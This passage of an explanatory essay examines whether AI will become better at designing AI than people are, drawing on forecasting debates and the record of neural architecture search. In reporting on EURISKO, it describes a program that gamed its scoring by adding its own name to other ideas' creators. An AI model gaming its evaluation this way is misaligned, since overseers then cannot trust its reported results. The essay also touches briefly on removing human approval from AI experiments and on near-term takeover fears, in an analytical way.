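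Chollet even claimed that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might be 50 times faster rather than 1,000, because they would still have to wait for experiments. If so, brains are a major bottleneck. But he made this guess in 2017, when the largest training runs used far less compute than they do now.

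### Research depends on people, institutions and hardware

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science by email that the idea of AI building better and better AI by itself is "nonsense". He argued that an AI cannot keep improving itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. He pointed out that programs that get better through feedback have existed for decades but still depend on human expertise and physical infrastructure.

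These are requirements for an AI that improves itself without people, whereas the hypothesis only requires AI to design its successors better than people do. Human AI researchers usually don't make their own chips either. If AI and human researchers have the same chips, a shortage slows both down and gives people no obvious advantage.

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think many other limits lie outside AI systems. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took a long time to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed, so they expect AI to take decades to transform society, and they reject scenarios of very sudden progress.

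In his keynote, Narayanan gave the example of factory owners who first tried to replace their steam engines with electric generators and leave everything else alone, which didn't work. They took 40 years to discover that they should rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) extend the argument to AI that improves itself. They think many limits on AI's power are external, so an AI could not overcome them just by improving its own design. For example, Narayanan notes that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and need thousands of people.

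The need for clinical trials is a good reason to doubt that better AI designers would quickly cure cancer, but it doesn't show that designing AI requires general ability, because new language models don't have to wait for clinical trials. Narayanan treats self-improvement, general AI and superintelligence as separate kinds of progress and says none implies the others. He mainly objects to the idea that self-improvement would automatically produce the other two.

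External limits might even make the hypothesis more likely. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate whether AI has to learn a job by doing it. Narayanan argues that it will often have to learn inside real organisations. That takes time, and mistakes can be expensive. But AI companies can let their models practise AI research in-house. AI might therefore master AI research years before it has enough experience of banks or hospitals to do the desk jobs there.

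Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, worries that companies will use AI almost entirely for further AI research, so that people outside notice its effects late and suddenly. She also thinks practice inside the companies and in simulations might produce a general system that learns new jobs from very few examples. In that case, any gap between surpassing humans at designing successors and reaching human-level general ability would be short. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended work would count against his position.

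Narayanan still expects people to keep an essential role. In a September 2026 note about Anthropic's chart of AI-led research, he predicts that AI will take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will do the work that connects these tasks, which is hard to write down. He doesn't base this prediction on his group's finding that AI agents lack creativity and judgement in research, because he thinks AI might soon overcome those weaknesses.

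He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now use AI to write almost all their code, but they still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. In the keynote he estimated that coding and debugging had been about a third of the job. The rest includes deciding what to build, understanding the finished code and taking responsibility for it.

Narayanan also warns that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. AI could make this worse if researchers all use similar models and end up with similar ideas. An AI might then outperform each human researcher, while a field made up of its copies progressed more slowly than a varied group of people.

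If people do keep some essential work, a team of people using AI will design better successors than AI alone, though AI could still become a superhuman AI researcher. Narayanan's prediction also applies to most cognitive jobs, so it gives no particular reason to expect AI research to be automated last. The same is true of a more recent remark by Chollet, whom the journalist Derek Thompson quoted in May 2026 as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish. If he is right, AI had reached neither milestone by then, but that doesn't show which will come first.

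Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if records from inside AI companies showed AI systems leading teams, making purchasing decisions and transferring large sums. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. But those are mostly general management skills, so an AI that had them would already be good at much more than designing AI.

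## The case that there is no single crossing point

AI might take over AI research piece by piece while people keep doing whatever is left. People and AI together could then do better than either alone for a long time, with no obvious date on which AI became the better designer. This differs from the arguments so far, in which designing AI is one skill and AI passes people at it on a particular date.

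General ability would probably arrive gradually too, as AI learned one kind of desk work after another. Suppose AI took three years to go from helping AI researchers to replacing them, and three years to do the same to other desk workers. The order would be clear if the second change began ten years after the first. But if it began only six months after, the two would overlap for two and a half years, and which one came first would depend on the tests people chose.

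The AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher milestone doesn't remove this difficulty. It compares AI working alone with people working without AI. That comparison has an answer even if AI takes over the research gradually, but a company halfway through the change would have neither kind of team, so it could only guess the result.

### Mediocre self-improvement should come first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an influential argument for gradual change. He reasoned that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many groups are trying to build an AI that is great at improving itself, one of them will first build an AI that is mediocre at it. People would put that AI to work, so progress would speed up before the better one arrived.

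He turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

Human evolution poses a problem for Christiano's view, because humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees with fairly similar brains. He replied that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness in the modern sense, whereas AI companies are, so the usefulness of their products should increase more smoothly.

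In a later written debate about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky argued that the jump from chimpanzees to humans shows that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once. If AI made a similar jump, there would be a single crossing point, and AI would probably surpass people at research and most other cognitive work at the same time.

He also objected that feedback loops can change suddenly even when their parts change smoothly, and gave the example of a nuclear chain reaction. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. Starting from 1,000 fissions, a reaction with k = 0.999 has almost certainly died out after 10,000 generations. With k = 1.001, it has grown to about 22 million fissions per generation.

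In AI research, k would be the number of further improvements that AI makes as a result of each improvement. While k is below 1, AI multiplies what people do but cannot keep progress going alone. Each human improvement leads to this many in total, counting itself:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k rose slowly, people would see research speed up a great deal before the loop could run without them, as Christiano expected. If k rose from 0.5 to above 1 within a few weeks, they would get hardly any warning.

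The two men mainly disagree about how long the mediocre stage lasts. Yudkowsky suggested a month, or possibly an hour. He pointed out that people took about 10,000 years, a moment in evolutionary time, to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI. But we can't tell from that comparison how many months an AI company would need. Companies have used AI in their research for well over a year, so if today's systems count as mediocre at self-improvement, a month was much too short.

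### People and AI as one research team

Some researchers think AI companies should try to prolong the period of shared work. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, propose "co-improvement", in which people build a first system and then do research with it, so that people and AI improve each other.

Automatic methods have already taken over parts of AI development one at a time. Ordinary training changes only a model's parameters. In newer methods, models also write some of their own training data and score their own answers. Developers of leading models now use both techniques routinely. Attempts to have AI change its own architecture and code are at a much earlier stage.

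Under co-improvement, people and AI would work together to choose problems, build tests, design experiments and study errors. Weston and Foerster want companies to measure how well a model collaborates on research and train it to do better, as they have done with coding.

Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement, in which people and AI do research together, to be faster than trying to remove people, because people and AI currently excel at different things. Major advances have also tended to need both new data and a new method, as AlexNet needed ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. Researchers hit many dead ends before reaching such advances, so Weston and Foerster think a good research partner would help. They also expect co-improvement to be safer, since people could redirect the work at each step if the AI were pursuing a badly chosen goal.

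Weston and Foerster argue for their proposal but don't test it, so they don't show that a mixed team of people and AI beats an automated one. People might also slow the team down. If AI can run a hundred small experiments overnight but a person has to approve each one, a company has a strong reason to stop asking for approval.

Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people at AI research eventually, and they expect co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself. Their proposal might delay the crossing and make it safer, but it would not prevent it. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Technologik similarly expects AI to find new architectures in the coming decade, at first through researchers and AI agents solving problems together that neither could solve alone.

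### Why Lambert expects self-improvement to lose efficiency

Nathan Lambert predicted in an earlier Interconnects post that people and AI would work "hand-in-hand" on AI research for at least a few years. In *Lossy self-improvement*, also on Interconnects, he explains why he thinks this won't lead to explosive progress. Recursive self-improvement requires AI to keep producing better AI, with each new model bringing a bigger improvement than the last and the process losing no efficiency. Lambert accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but he expects more waste and repetition as companies add more agents and compute. He therefore expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

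One obstacle is that agents are best at improving a single score, while leading researchers have to make many ideas work together. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He remembers similar excitement about automating the choice of architectures and settings when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but says this automation never changed his job.

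Managing many agents is difficult too. A researcher can get a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Lambert thinks only some people could make good use of 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. He expects AI managers to have the same difficulty, because copies of similar models tend to suggest similar solutions. Company politics also adds delay, since executives have to decide which teams get expensive compute.

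These are informed judgements about how AI companies work, and Lambert doesn't measure how much efficiency each round loses. Friction leads to straight-line progress only if the losses grow as AI improves. If every improvement made research 10% faster and friction always removed half the benefit, research would still speed up by 5% each time, which is exponential growth.

Lambert's forecast suggests the reverse of the order the hypothesis predicts. He thinks AI could soon be able to replace most remote workers, but he doesn't expect it to take the jobs of top AI researchers any time soon. AI would then match the typical worker while people were still better at designing AI.

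### How the remaining tasks limit the speed-up

Lambert illustrates the limits on parallel work with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. The same formula shows how much a project gains when AI speeds up only part of it. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project runs faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI learns to do 80 days of a 100-day research project 10 times faster, that part takes 8 days. The other 20 days don't change, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, which is only 5 times faster.

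The table gives the overall speed-up for larger shares.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

When AI is very fast, the last tasks to be automated matter most. With AI that works 100 times faster, automating the first 80% of a project makes it about 5 times faster, while automating the final 1% takes it from 50 times faster to 100. An AI that does 95% of AI research very well may therefore speed up research much less than its share of the work suggests. If the missing 5% is research taste, people with good taste become more valuable as AI takes over the other work.

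A real team may gain even less than the formula implies. A team might have two senior researchers who choose experiments and eight engineers who run them, all fully occupied. If AI takes over the engineers' work, the team won't run more experiments unless the senior researchers can choose faster or the engineers can learn to choose well.

But a company wouldn't have to keep working the same way. In the 100-day project, suppose that researchers spend the 20 unautomated days deciding which designs are worth coding. Once coding is fast, they could decide less carefully, code three times as many designs and use small tests to choose among them. AI working at 100 times human speed could do the resulting 240 days' worth of coding in 2.4 days. If the researchers needed only 10 days for their decisions, the project would take 12.4 days, making it about 8 times faster than at first, even though Amdahl's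 law gave a maximum speedup of 5 times.

This works only if AI is fast enough. At 10 times human speed, the additional coding would take 24 days and the whole project 34, longer than the 28 days under the old plan. The company also needs enough compute for all those tests, and faster coding doesn't help with decisions that small tests cannot settle. The limit of 5 is therefore a fair guide to the period soon after AI takes over 80% of the work, but it becomes a poor one once researchers have had time to adapt.

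### A gradual takeover can end abruptly

Even if AI takes over research gradually, the last part could be short and steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but very steep. The post describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. He predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and would become far better than people within another year.

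Davidson's model also supports a mild version of the hypothesis. According to *The AI explosion might never happen*, he expects AI to contribute to AI research somewhat before it contributes to the wider economy.

Amdahl's law shows how steady automation can make research speed up sharply near the end. Suppose AI works 100 times faster than people and starts the year doing 80% of AI research. Every three months, it takes over another 5%. Research would start the year about 5 times faster than people working alone, and would be about 6 times faster after three months, 9 times after six and 17 times after nine. By the end of the year, it would be 100 times faster. Most of the acceleration would come in the final quarter, even though AI took over the same amount of work in every quarter.

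As AI takes over the last research tasks, progress could speed up more gradually, because those tasks may be the hardest to automate and experiments still need compute. It could also speed up more sharply, since faster research might help AI learn the remaining tasks sooner.

An inexact threshold can still be useful for making decisions. The blogger Zvi accepts that recursive self-improvement has no exact starting moment, but he thinks it still makes sense to speak of a point where it has clearly begun, with people less and less involved and progress still accelerating.

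### Christiano's view in November 2026

Christiano now thinks the steep part could be very close. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the text of three public lectures, he asks why AI systems might be far more capable within 6 to 12 months. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports the board member's argument that AI brought more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. He admitted that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but companies are also investing much more in automating it.

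The comparison suggests that AI research could change quickly, but not that it will change before other fields. If Christiano is right about mathematics, AI transformed another demanding field first.

Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down, in an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026). He said the developments that had most changed his mind over the previous two months were AI's results in mathematics and computer science research, and evidence from Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled. He still thinks much of his past writing was right, but said AI had moved "way faster than I anticipated".

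Christiano's forecast is a personal judgement, and his most urgent warnings are unusual even among people who worry about AI. He has said there is a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier and says most people in AI safety think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

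He still describes a gradual speed-up, in which AI does a growing share of the research and increases both the amount and the quality of the work. But his 2018 test now looks harder to pass. The world economy is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon doubled world output in a single year, there would be no time for a slower doubling first. His prediction could still hold if factories, power stations and laws held the economy back for several years after AI had overtaken people.

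## What machine search for neural architectures has achieved

For about ten years, programs have competed with people at designing neural architectures, one part of AI research. The early programs could not read a sentence or plan a meeting, but some produced networks that beat the best human designs of the day. These results are the most direct evidence that a machine can surpass people at designing AI while remaining far below them at nearly everything else.

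People have always decided what architecture search programs could build and how to score the results, and those decisions can be a large part of the design.

### EURISKO and the notation it searched in

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat ran into this problem long before modern neural networks. In the 1970s he wrote a program called AM, which looked for interesting mathematical ideas by making small changes to definitions it already had. His next program, EURISKO, could also change its own heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to choose which changes to try. Lenat hoped it would keep getting better at discovery.

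EURISKO's best-known success was at Traveller, a game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget and then fight with it. The program simulated many battles and adjusted its fleet. Lenat entered the resulting fleet in a national tournament in 1981 and won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again. EURISKO managed this despite being able to do very little else. But Lenat regularly went through its results and threw out the bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory.

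EURISKO gave a higher value to heuristics that had led to good discoveries. One of its new heuristics exploited this rule by adding its own name to the list of creators of other valuable ideas.

In a 1984 paper, *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that much of AM's success came from its programming language, Lisp. A Lisp program can check whether two lists are equal by comparing their items one pair at a time until both lists run out. If a random change deletes the item comparison, the program only checks whether the lists run out together. It then tests whether they have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Many mathematical ideas can be written as short Lisp programs, so small random changes to them often produce another meaningful idea.

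Heuristics were much longer programs, and random changes usually broke them. For EURISKO, Lenat had to invent a new notation in which small changes to a heuristic made sense again. He therefore did some of the discovery himself, by choosing a notation in which good ideas were close together.

### How a neural architecture search works

Modern architecture searches also need someone to choose the notation. Two Google researchers, Zoph and Le, popularized the method with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They wanted a program to design a network that would sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes, such as cats and lorries.

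They first defined a search space, the set of networks the program could propose. These networks consisted of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image to detect patterns. For each layer, the program chose the filters' height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each) and their number (24, 36, 48 or 64). That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 options per layer, or about 10²⁷ possible 15-layer networks. The program also chose which earlier layers fed into each later one, so the real number was far larger.

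A neural network called the controller proposed the designs. It wrote out each design one choice at a time, with each choice depending on the ones before it. The controller had only two layers of 35 units, tiny even by the standards of 2016.

The system then built each proposed network and trained it for 50 passes through a set of 45,000 photographs. The network's score was the cube of its best accuracy on another 5,000 photographs during the last five passes. Cubing makes differences between good networks larger. For example, increasing accuracy from 90% to 93% raises the score from 0.73 to 0.80.

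Finally, reinforcement learning updated the controller. If R is the score of a design and b is a running average of recent results, the procedure changes the controller's parameters in proportion to:

(R − b) × ∇ log P(design)

P(design) is the probability the controller gave to the design, and ∇ log P(design) is the direction of change that would make the design more likely. The controller becomes more likely to repeat its choices when a network scores above the recent average, and less likely when it scores below. The system repeated this loop until it had trained 12,800 networks.

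The search used 800 graphics chips at once. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), it took three to four weeks. A single chip would have needed roughly 46 to 61 years.

The table compares some of the resulting networks with DenseNet, the best human design at the time.

| Network | Who designed it | Parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 layers | Program | 4.2 million | 5.50% |
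| 39 layers | Program, with pooling layers placed by people | 7.1 million | 4.47% |
| 39 layers, with 40 more filters per layer | Program, then enlarged by people | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| DenseNet | People | 27.2 million | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC, a later version | People | 25.6 million | 3.46% |

The 3.65% result beat the older DenseNet by 0.09 percentage points, or nine photographs in a test set of 10,000. But Zoph and Le had helped a good deal. They decided where to put the pooling layers, which shrink the image as it passes through the network. After the search, they also tuned the training settings and widened every layer of the winning network. The newer DenseNet had a lower error with fewer parameters, though Zoph and Le note that it used a space-saving technique they had not tried.

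Their search did better on language, where it designed a recurrent cell, a unit that reads text one word at a time and updates a memory. Models were scored on perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The best earlier model scored 66.0 with 24 million parameters. A network built from the new cell scored 64.0 with 25 million, and a larger one scored 62.4. The cell also slightly improved Google's translation system when Zoph and Le added it without any tuning.

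That lead ended in 2017, when Gábor Melis and colleagues tuned the LSTM, a recurrent cell that people had designed in the 1990s, more carefully than earlier researchers had. The tuned LSTM beat the newer designs on the same test. Part of the program's apparent advantage had come from comparing its cell with badly tuned human-designed ones.

### Searches that beat the best human designs

Training thousands of networks on a large collection of images took too much computation, so researchers began to search on small collections and transfer the results to large ones. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes the usual approach, in which the program designs one small block of layers, called a cell, that people repeat to build a full network.

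Google's NASNet (2017) came from a machine search for cells, small blocks of layers that a network repeats. The search ran on the CIFAR-10 image dataset for four days with 500 graphics chips. Researchers then stacked copies of the winning cells into a larger network for ImageNet. That network classified 82.7% of the test images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best human design, and needed 28% less computation.

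AmoebaNet, another Google project, replaced the controller with evolution. The program kept a population of networks and repeatedly copied a good one, made a random change to the copy and removed the oldest network. The search ran for a week on 450 chips. People then enlarged the resulting network, which reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet.

In these cases, search programs beat skilled people who had worked on image classification for years, even though the programs contained no knowledge of images or any other subject. These results confirm the narrowest version of the hypothesis for one kind of network at one time, though the programs used much more compute than a typical human designer had.

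Progress on language models was harder. The Evolved Transformer (2019) began its search from the human-designed transformer. With about 38% fewer parameters, it could match a large transformer's translation quality. Primer (2021) searched among lower-level operations. The two changes that mattered most were simple: squaring the output of a common function inside the network and adding a small convolution to the attention layers. With 1.9 billion parameters, Primer matched an ordinary transformer's performance using about a third of the compute.

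Nvidia used the squaring trick in Nemotron-4, a family of large language models released in 2024, but it was only one component of an architecture that people had designed.

AutoML-Zero (2020) started with much less human knowledge than NASNet. Google researchers removed layers and other ready-made parts from the search space, leaving only basic mathematical operations such as adding and multiplying lists of numbers. An evolutionary search then built complete learning algorithms from these operations. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, a method people had worked out by the 1980s, and then some more recent techniques. This was impressive, but the search used its compute to catch up with human researchers, whereas NASNet could beat them because it started with most of what they knew.

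### Random choices and designs that don't transfer

If people have put most of their knowledge into the search space, even a bad search should find good networks. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested this in 2019 with a search that picked candidates at random. Like some other newer searches, it saved compute by training one large network that contained all the candidates, so that they shared its parameters. It did about as well as leading search algorithms, and sometimes better.

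That year, Kaicheng Yu and colleagues compared several search algorithms with random picks from the same search spaces and also found little difference on average. Part of the problem was that the candidates shared parameters, which often led to them being ranked in the wrong order.

Random search doesn't always do so well. In Zoph and Le's comparison on their language task, the controller's best networks clearly beat the best random ones. Their search space was probably less carefully designed, which left more for the controller to learn. In the search spaces of 2019, nearly every network was good, so much of the credit belonged to the people who had designed those spaces.

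Researchers also found that improvements often disappeared in a new setting. Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google (2021) put many published changes to the transformer into the same code and trained them under the same conditions. Most made no meaningful difference. The changes that helped were mostly minor, or made the model larger or required more computation to run it.

People had designed most of these changes, so the problem is not limited to machine search. But an automatic search may be more exposed to it, because it tries so many designs and keeps the ones that happen to suit the test. Scale can also remove a real advantage. For example, an architecture that favours connections between neighbouring words could help a small model that has seen little text, but a large model may learn to favour them from its data, in which case the design adds nothing.

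### Language models as the designers

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose changes to neural architectures. A language model can edit any line of a program, so people no longer have to list every option in advance.

To use Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The system picks a program from its database and gives it to a language model, along with some earlier attempts and their scores. The model generates an edit. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program, scores it and stores it in the database, where it can be edited again. Tests that need little computation remove bad candidates before the more demanding ones begin.

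The original version used two Google models, the fast Gemini Flash to cover many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro to make better suggestions (Google DeepMind, 2025).

AlphaEvolve has beaten human experts on some well-known problems. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

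Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve also made an important kernel in Gemini, Google's leading family of models, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A kernel is the low-level code that carries out one operation on a chip. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time, which by Amdahl's law is the most that any speed-up of it could have saved.

The faster kernel performs the same calculation as before, so it is an engineering improvement rather than a new architecture. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a summary of the system's first year, describes a circuit that went into the company's next AI chips and says the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers. It also says AlphaEvolve has helped improve "neural network building blocks", but it doesn't claim Gemini uses an architecture AlphaEvolve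 designed.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, made a much simpler system called "autoresearch", which gives an AI agent the code for training a small language model. According to VentureBeat, the agent proposes a change, edits the code, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of text using the model's predictions. In one night, the agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

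Karpathy then left it running for longer, and it carried out about 700 experiments in two days (also reported in Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). About 20 of the changes helped and carried over to larger models. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or roughly 0.6% per successful change.

Many of these changes corrected settings that Karpathy, a very experienced researcher, had overlooked when he tuned the code by hand, so the agent did beat a skilled person at this task. But it did so by methodically checking details on a small model, and the result is weak evidence about leading models. A company could still use the same method on its own code, where small improvements like these add up.

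### New architectures from AI agents

Several groups have asked language models to design new architectures instead of finding better settings for existing ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the most ambitious early attempt, a system called ASI-Arch, in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*.

The system worked on linear attention. In a standard transformer, a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons between words. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so ten times the text needs only ten times the work. The summary loses information, so researchers keep looking for better ways to update it. Xu and colleagues used DeltaNet, a human design, as the baseline to improve on.

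ASI-Arch divided the work among language-model agents. One proposed an architecture and wrote the code, another trained it and fixed bugs, and a third analyzed the results and recorded lessons for the next round. Each architecture's score gave equal weight to how well the network predicted text, how well it did on standard tests, and another language model's rating of the design. Automatic checks rejected ideas that were too similar to earlier ones and stopped training runs whose results looked implausibly good.

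The system tested 1,773 designs at 20 million parameters. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the filters. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as better than any existing design in that comparison. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The project took about 20,000 GPU hours, which would cost around $40,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

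The best of the five averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, compared with 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, and 51.04% for DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues emphasise that its gain over DeltaNet is nearly three times Mamba2's.

However, ASI-Arch had used eight of those tests during the search. The winning network beat DeltaNet by 1.52 percentage points on those eight but by only 0.25 on the six new ones. Across all five networks, the average gain was 0.77 points on the old tests and 0.29 on the new. Less than half of the improvement carried over, though that still supports Xu and colleagues' claim that the search didn't merely fit its own tests. Another of the five, HierGateNet, scored slightly lower overall than the winner but gained 0.66 points on the new tests, so it may be the better architecture.

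Three quarters of all proposals beat the human baseline, either because the language model is a superb designer or because the baseline is easy to beat at that size. The modest gains at 1.3 billion parameters suggest that the second explanation is at least partly true.

Xu and colleagues found that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly as the system ran more experiments, and they conclude that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. But a search with a fixed chance of success on each attempt would also produce linear growth. The average quality of the system's best designs did keep rising.

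ASI-Arch relied heavily on human ideas too. Its developers gave it a library of notes from about 100 papers on linear attention. They then used a language model to trace the source of each part of the designs, and it attributed 52% of the ideas to this library, or 49% for the 105 best designs. The strongest networks mostly combined several known kinds of processing and learned how much weight to give each. Human researchers also build on each other's papers, so this reliance doesn't disqualify the results, but it makes them look less like a break with human design.

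In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) split architecture design into two parts. In one, AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to arrange basic building blocks into new architectures. The agents tested networks with millions of parameters, and the researchers then scaled the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. At 1 billion, the new designs consistently beat the architecture of Llama 3.2, a human-designed model from 2024. The best transformer design was 2.4% more accurate on practical tasks, and the best hybrid, which mixed transformer and Mamba layers, was 3.8% more accurate. Some designs also improved faster than Llama's as compute grew.

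In AIRA-Design, 20 agents had to write new attention mechanisms themselves. On two long-text tests, their best designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results. One agent slightly beat the best published score on a benchmark based on Karpathy's project.

The agents beat a human design when they arranged existing parts but fell just short when they had to invent one. The second comparison was harder, because Llama 3.2 was not the best human architecture available in 2026, whereas the long-text results were the best on record. Still, this is what one would expect if AI had overtaken people at searching through designs but not at thinking of new kinds.

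A more recent project has narrowed this difference. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents found a new mechanism, Context-First DeltaNet, after testing only 63 candidates. It extends GDN2, a human design that stores its memory of the text in a table of numbers and retrieves different information for different queries. The agents added a simpler memory that returns the same information whatever the query. This simpler memory learns first, and the table then learns only to correct its errors.

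For example, suppose the correct values for three requests are 11, 12 and 13. The simple memory could learn 12, which is roughly right for all of them, and the table would only have to store corrections of −1, 0 and 1. This simple idea changes how the network learns, not just how its layers are arranged. The new architecture beat GDN2 and two other recent human designs in the search, and its developers report that it remained effective at about 1.3 billion parameters.

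### How far the results are from a leading model

A test at 1.3 billion parameters is much larger than the experiments used in these searches but still tiny by the standards of AI companies. ASI-Arch's search runs used 20 million parameters and 1 billion tokens, and its final tests used 1.3 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the final tests needed about 1,000 times as much compute as each search run. Some of the gains therefore persisted through a large increase in scale.

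But GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, needed about 2,700 times as much compute again, and today's leading models are much larger still. A small improvement could easily disappear at that scale, as the gains from many human ideas have.

There is no public evidence that a leading company has adopted a complete architecture from any of these searches. This is weaker evidence against the searches than it seems, because companies now keep most details of their architectures secret. They have also tuned their chips, kernels and training methods for the transformer, so a new architecture has to be good enough to justify changing all of these.

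Nobody has run a fair contest between machine search and human experts. ASI-Arch's developers say that people typically need months of expert work to produce one leading design of this kind. A proper comparison would give a team of experts the same starting point and the same 20,000 hours of chip time that ASI-Arch had, then test both sets of designs at a model size neither side had used. Until then, a claim that machines are better designers rests on comparing a large new search with older human work.

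### Search or design?

In *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, Li, Li and Li (2026) distinguish finding a better design in a fixed space from changing the system that does the searching. Zoph and Le's controller could only find better designs in a fixed space. It could choose a 5-pixel filter over a 3-pixel one, but it could not replace convolution with a newly invented operation such as attention. The image classifiers it designed could not design anything, so finding a better one did not improve the next search.

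Li and colleagues consider the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, the clearest public example of the other kind. The agent changed the tools and procedures around its language model but not the model itself. For example, it learned to view part of a file instead of the whole file, and to write several solutions and pick the best. After 80 rounds, the share of real programming problems it solved had risen from 20% to 50%. In a version where the agent doing the editing could not improve, the share reached only 39%.

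So a system can benefit from improving its own designer, at least for a while. But people still chose the tests, decided which earlier versions new ones could be built from, and wrote the outer loop, which the agent could not change. Li and colleagues also note that two implementations of the same idea, more precise file editing, solved 23.3% and 40.5% of the problems. Much of the benefit came from getting the details right, which automatic search is good at.

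This record shows that machines can outdo people at searching a space that people have defined, when a program can score the results. They have done so for some image classifiers since 2017, and now do so for kernels, training settings and probably small language-model architectures. It is much less clear whether machines are also better at deciding what to search for. Context-First DeltaNet is the best sign here that they might become better at this, but people had chosen linear attention as the problem and GDN2 as one of the designs to beat.

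Machine search now covers more of the design work. In 2016, people listed 64 options for each layer. Ten years later, they can give an agent some code and a score to improve, and let it write almost anything. If people contribute only an instruction such as "make this model predict text better", it would be odd to give them most of the credit for the architecture.

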